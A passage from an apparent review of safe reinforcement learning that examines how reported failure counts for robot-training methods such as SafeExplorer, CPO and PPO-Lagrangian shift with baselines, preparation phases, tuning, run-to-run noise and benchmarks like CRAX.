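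### The baseline sets the size of the ratio

Daneshmand and colleagues chose standard PPO as the baseline for their main result, but they also reported falls for several other learners. The table divides each learner's average number of falls by SafeExplorer's, so a value below 1 means that SafeExplorer fell more often.

| Baseline | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 255 | 43 | 21 |
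| PPO with recovery and relabelling | 85 | 60 | 2.1 |
| CPO | 1.1 | 0.97 | 45 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.6 | 4.1 | 15 |

The same HalfCheetah runs show either a 255-fold reduction in failures or an increase of about 70%, depending on the baseline. Comparing a new method with an unprotected baseline shows how much protection helps, while comparing it with a protected one shows whether it improves on existing protection. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' factor of two comes from the second kind of comparison, where large differences are usually harder to get.

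The strength of a baseline can also depend on its implementation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, compares different implementations of the same algorithms. For CPO, average reward divided by average cost was 0.56 with the benchmark team's code, and 0.27 and 0.17 with two other versions. A new method could look two or three times as good against CPO depending on which implementation its designers used.

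A method's settings also affect its failure count. In a separate test on the Go1, Daneshmand and colleagues made the safe region so wide that the recovery policy hardly ever took over. The method then reduced failures by a factor of 1.6 relative to PPO, instead of 21.

### Failures before the count begins

Most protective methods rely on preparation done before the failure count begins, such as SQRL's practice phase, collecting Recovery RL's recorded failures or creating PR-SRL's safe teacher. The totals leave out any failures that happened during this preparation. Writing a controller by hand might cause no failures, while training one by trial and error might cause thousands.

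The omission matters most when the published count is close to zero. Dyna-SAuR had at most one counted failure per run on the cart, but the count excludes the 30,000 steps of unprotected data collection that came first. If the usual limit of 500 steps per episode also applied to this phase, it contained at least 60 episodes. If one in ten of them ended in failure, the count would leave out at least six failures.

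### Adding the recovery policy's falls

Daneshmand and colleagues counted failures unusually thoroughly. They included the falls that happened while their recovery policies were learning to stabilise each robot, then recalculated the reduction in falls.

If P is the number of falls with standard PPO, S the number with SafeExplorer and R the number while training the recovery policy, the reduction for a single task is P/(S + R). If n tasks share the recovery policy, each one bears an equal part of its falls:

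reduction = P/(S + R/n)

On Ant, this gives 37,600/(866 + 17,723) = 2.0 for one task and 37,600/(866 + 3,545) = 8.5 for five.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with standard PPO (P) | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls with SafeExplorer (S) | 15.3 | 866 | 830 |
| Falls while training the recovery policy (R) | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Reduction without R | 255 | 43 | 21 |
| Reduction with R, one task | 21.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
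| Reduction with R, five tasks | 80 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Reduction with R, 40 runs | 200 | 29 | 18 |

Daneshmand and colleagues calculated the last row because 40 runs in their study used a recovery policy. Those runs repeated the same tasks with different random seeds and learning methods. Researchers need these repeats but a robot's owner does not, so for the owner n is the number of different tasks the robot will learn. To get half of the reduction in the fourth row, about 11 tasks would have to share the recovery policy on HalfCheetah, 20 on Ant and 7 on the Go1. It would also have to work equally well on all of them, but Ant's success rate varied a good deal between two learners on the same task.

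R depends on when the count stops. Recovery training continued past the snapshots the researchers used. Over the full run, it caused 199, 21,425 and 5,798 falls, which lowers the single-task reductions to 18.2, 1.7 and 2.6. These figures are fairer if choosing a good snapshot requires seeing the whole run.

SafeExplorer still had fewer falls than standard PPO on all three robots. The comparison with cost-limited learners changes more, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian need no recovery policy. With R included, SafeExplorer had about 183 falls on HalfCheetah, compared with 17 for CPO and 9 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Ant it had 18,589, compared with 838 and 3,586. It still fell least only on the Go1, with 6,299 falls compared with 12,859 for PPO-Lagrangian. On HalfCheetah and Ant, someone who had to train everything on the robot itself would therefore have fewer falls with a cost limit, but a lower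 reward.

There are good reasons not to add R in full. Each recovery episode started from a randomised posture, sometimes already close to falling, so many of the falls had little to do with exploration. Daneshmand and colleagues would do this training in simulation or in a controlled rig, where falls do little damage. The HalfCheetah figure is also uncertain, because it comes from an older version of the training code whose rule for ending an episode is no longer available.

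But a simulator good enough to train a recovery policy might also be good enough for much of the main task, in which case the falls avoided during that task could also have happened in simulation, where they do little harm. The case for SafeExplorer is strongest when a robot's simulator is reliable for balance but unreliable for the task the robot has to learn. García and Fernández give a similar reason for learning on the real machine, which is that behaviour learned in simulation often performs much worse outside it.

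### Failures spent on finding the settings

Published counts usually cover only the chosen setting, not the others tried during tuning. Daneshmand and colleagues tuned PPO with recovery and relabelling on the Go1 by trying three sizes of safe region, which averaged 1,566, 2,132 and 2,963 falls. Trying each size once would cause about 6,660 falls, more than four times the count for the safest size.

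This small search took 59 runs and about 168,000 falls, including a second method and repeated runs. In a simulator, it uses only computing time. It would not be feasible on a real Go1, so a designer would have to accept the default settings or tune them in simulation and hope that they also work on the robot.

A method that works across a wide range of settings is safer in practice than its best result suggests. SafeExplorer's reward on HalfCheetah changed little over a thousandfold range of the imitation weight, but multiplying the default weight by ten raised falls from 33 to 142. Reward peaked at that higher weight, so a designer who tuned for reward alone would have picked the more dangerous setting.

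### What a count of zero can show

Suppose each episode has the same independent probability p of ending in failure. The chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

After 300 episodes without a failure, a failure rate of 1% is still plausible at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free episodes. For the Go1, whose episodes last ten seconds, that is more than eight hours of walking without a fall.

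Training episodes are not independent, though, because all episodes in a run share one agent. If that agent learns an unsafe behavior, it may fail many times in a row. Treating each run as a single observation is more cautious. PR-SRL had no crashes in ten runs, but by this method up to 26% of its future runs could still have at least one. One of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' safety policies had no failures in three runs, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 63% for future runs with failures.

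Nonzero counts have the same problem. SafeExplorer's Ant runs averaged 866 falls, with a standard deviation of 718 between runs. If falls were independent and equally likely in every run, the standard deviation would be about √866, or 29. A few bad runs account for much of the total, so adding runs improves the estimate far more than making each run longer.

With ten runs, the 95% interval for SafeExplorer's average on Ant is roughly 350 to 1,380 falls. CPO averaged 838 falls, with an interval of about 730 to 950, so we can't tell from these data which method falls less. Daneshmand and colleagues also ran PPO with recovery and relabelling on HalfCheetah in two sets of ten runs with the same settings, and it averaged 1,298 failures in one set and 2,852 in the other.

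Large effects can still be detected despite this much noise. The 95% intervals for SafeExplorer's reductions relative to PPO are 148 to 491 on HalfCheetah, 27 to 79 on Ant and 18 to 25 on the Go1. A twofold difference measured over four runs, as in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' study, is much less certain. For typical data, the 95% interval extends 1.6 standard deviations either side of the average with four runs and 0.7 with ten.

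Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly such intervals narrow by training every method 20 times. For final rewards and costs, half the width of the interval was about 90% of the average with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and then shrank slowly. On the hardest tasks, it was still around 30% with 20 runs because agents occasionally learned nothing useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree, so a small study can look precise by chance.

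### Runs that never succeed

The number of failures before success is hard to compare when some runs never succeed. On HalfCheetah, Daneshmand and colleagues defined success as reaching a reward of 4,800. SafeExplorer succeeded in three of ten runs, after 11 to 47 falls. PPO with recovery, relabelling and a penalty succeeded in five of ten, after 80 to 698 falls.

Daneshmand and colleagues publish the number of successes beside the number of falls, and treat an unsuccessful run as one that would have needed at least that many falls to succeed. Scoring an unsuccessful run by its total falls alone would not work, because a robot that stood still throughout would get a perfect score. The successful SafeExplorer runs had clearly fewer falls, but the difference between three successes and five could easily be chance.

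Failure counts also depend on the definition of success. The threshold of 4,800 comes from the standard HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early, and no method in the study reached it on average. If a single crossing of the threshold counted as success, rather than a full window above it, standard PPO would succeed on the Go1 in all ten runs instead of five, and SafeExplorer's falls before success would drop from 154 to 120.

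### CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium

Shared benchmarks remove many of these differences by fixing the tasks, costs and training length. CRAX, from June 2026, has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty:

- a simple point robot drives to goals, circles a centre or pushes a block
- a humanoid moves forward under a speed limit or a low ceiling
- a six-legged robot walks with some feet off the ground
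- a two-legged robot steps around hazards
- a two-part arm reaches for a target

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe learning methods and ordinary PPO for 500 million steps, with ten runs each, and tested the final policies in 128 episodes. The simulation runs on a graphics processor, and the whole evaluation took two weeks on one processor. They estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

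They also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the cost limit on average during training, at the easiest level. On Humanoid Velocity, the task with the speed limit, P3O and both Lagrangian methods exceeded the cost limit before meeting it at the end. FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can change the policy while keeping expected cost in bounds, stayed within the limit throughout. But it barely learned this task, so its humanoid may never have learned to move fast.

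A low overshoot can also mean that the limit was too easy to meet. No method exceeded the limit on the low-ceiling task or the path with hazards, where even ordinary PPO finished within it. On every task where either version of PPO-Lagrangian overshot, the version with PID control overshot less than the ordinary one. This supports the PID design better than the final results do, since those were similar for the two versions.

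The overshoot measure uses the cost of test episodes run at intervals during training, so it may miss unsafe steps that exploration noise caused between tests. It is also not a total of unsafe events.

Most results on Safety-Gymnasium contain less information about training. The benchmark paper's comparison tables list an average reward and an average cost for each algorithm. *OmniSafe* (2023), which describes a library of safe learning algorithms, lists the same averages after 10 million steps and adds curves that show when the cost was above the limit of 25. *SB-TRPO* averages costs over the last 50 training episodes of a 20-million-step run. If episodes last 1,000 steps, those 50 episodes make up 0.25% of the training.

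Some algorithms in *OmniSafe* end an episode as soon as its cost goes out of range, so their average cost is exactly 25.00. The robot has less time to incur cost and may be no more careful than before. Comparing that figure with the cost of full-length episodes would be misleading.

Results don't carry over reliably between benchmarks. In its original tests, Saute RL kept costs far below those of the algorithms it was compared with, but in CRAX it met the cost limit in only 6 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, while PPO-Lagrangian met it in 23. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues used their own version of Saute RL and different tasks, and either could explain the change. They also made the navigation tasks harder than the originals in Safety-Gymnasium, and they warn against comparing scores between the two benchmarks.

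Even within CRAX, tuning can change how the methods rank. FOCOPS performed best on the block-pushing task, but changing one general PPO setting raised the rewards of three other methods from 25–34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS.

### Evidence from physical robots

Three of the methods covered so far have results from real machines: PR-SRL on the NAO robot, Recovery RL on a surgical robot and SOOPER on a race car.

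The hardware results support the simulated ones, since protection helped in both. But they are weak evidence of how much it helps, because the surgical robot had only three runs per method and the race car's result is a cost rather than a count of collisions.

The causes of failure can also differ. The surgical robot's failures all came from dangers the critic missed, whereas most failures in the simulated maze happened after the recovery policy had taken over. A designer who used the maze results to decide what to improve on the robot would have worked on the recovery policy instead of the critic.

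Differences in training length also make failure counts hard to compare. Daneshmand and colleagues don't claim that their method is ready for hardware. They contrast SafeExplorer's runs, which correspond to at least 44 hours of movement, with about 20 minutes of real-world training in a 2023 study by Smith and colleagues. On the Go1, 20 minutes is 120,000 steps, less than 1% of the simulated run. The method with the fewest falls over 16 million steps may not have the fewest over the first 120,000, especially if the real robot starts with a policy that already learned to walk in simulation.
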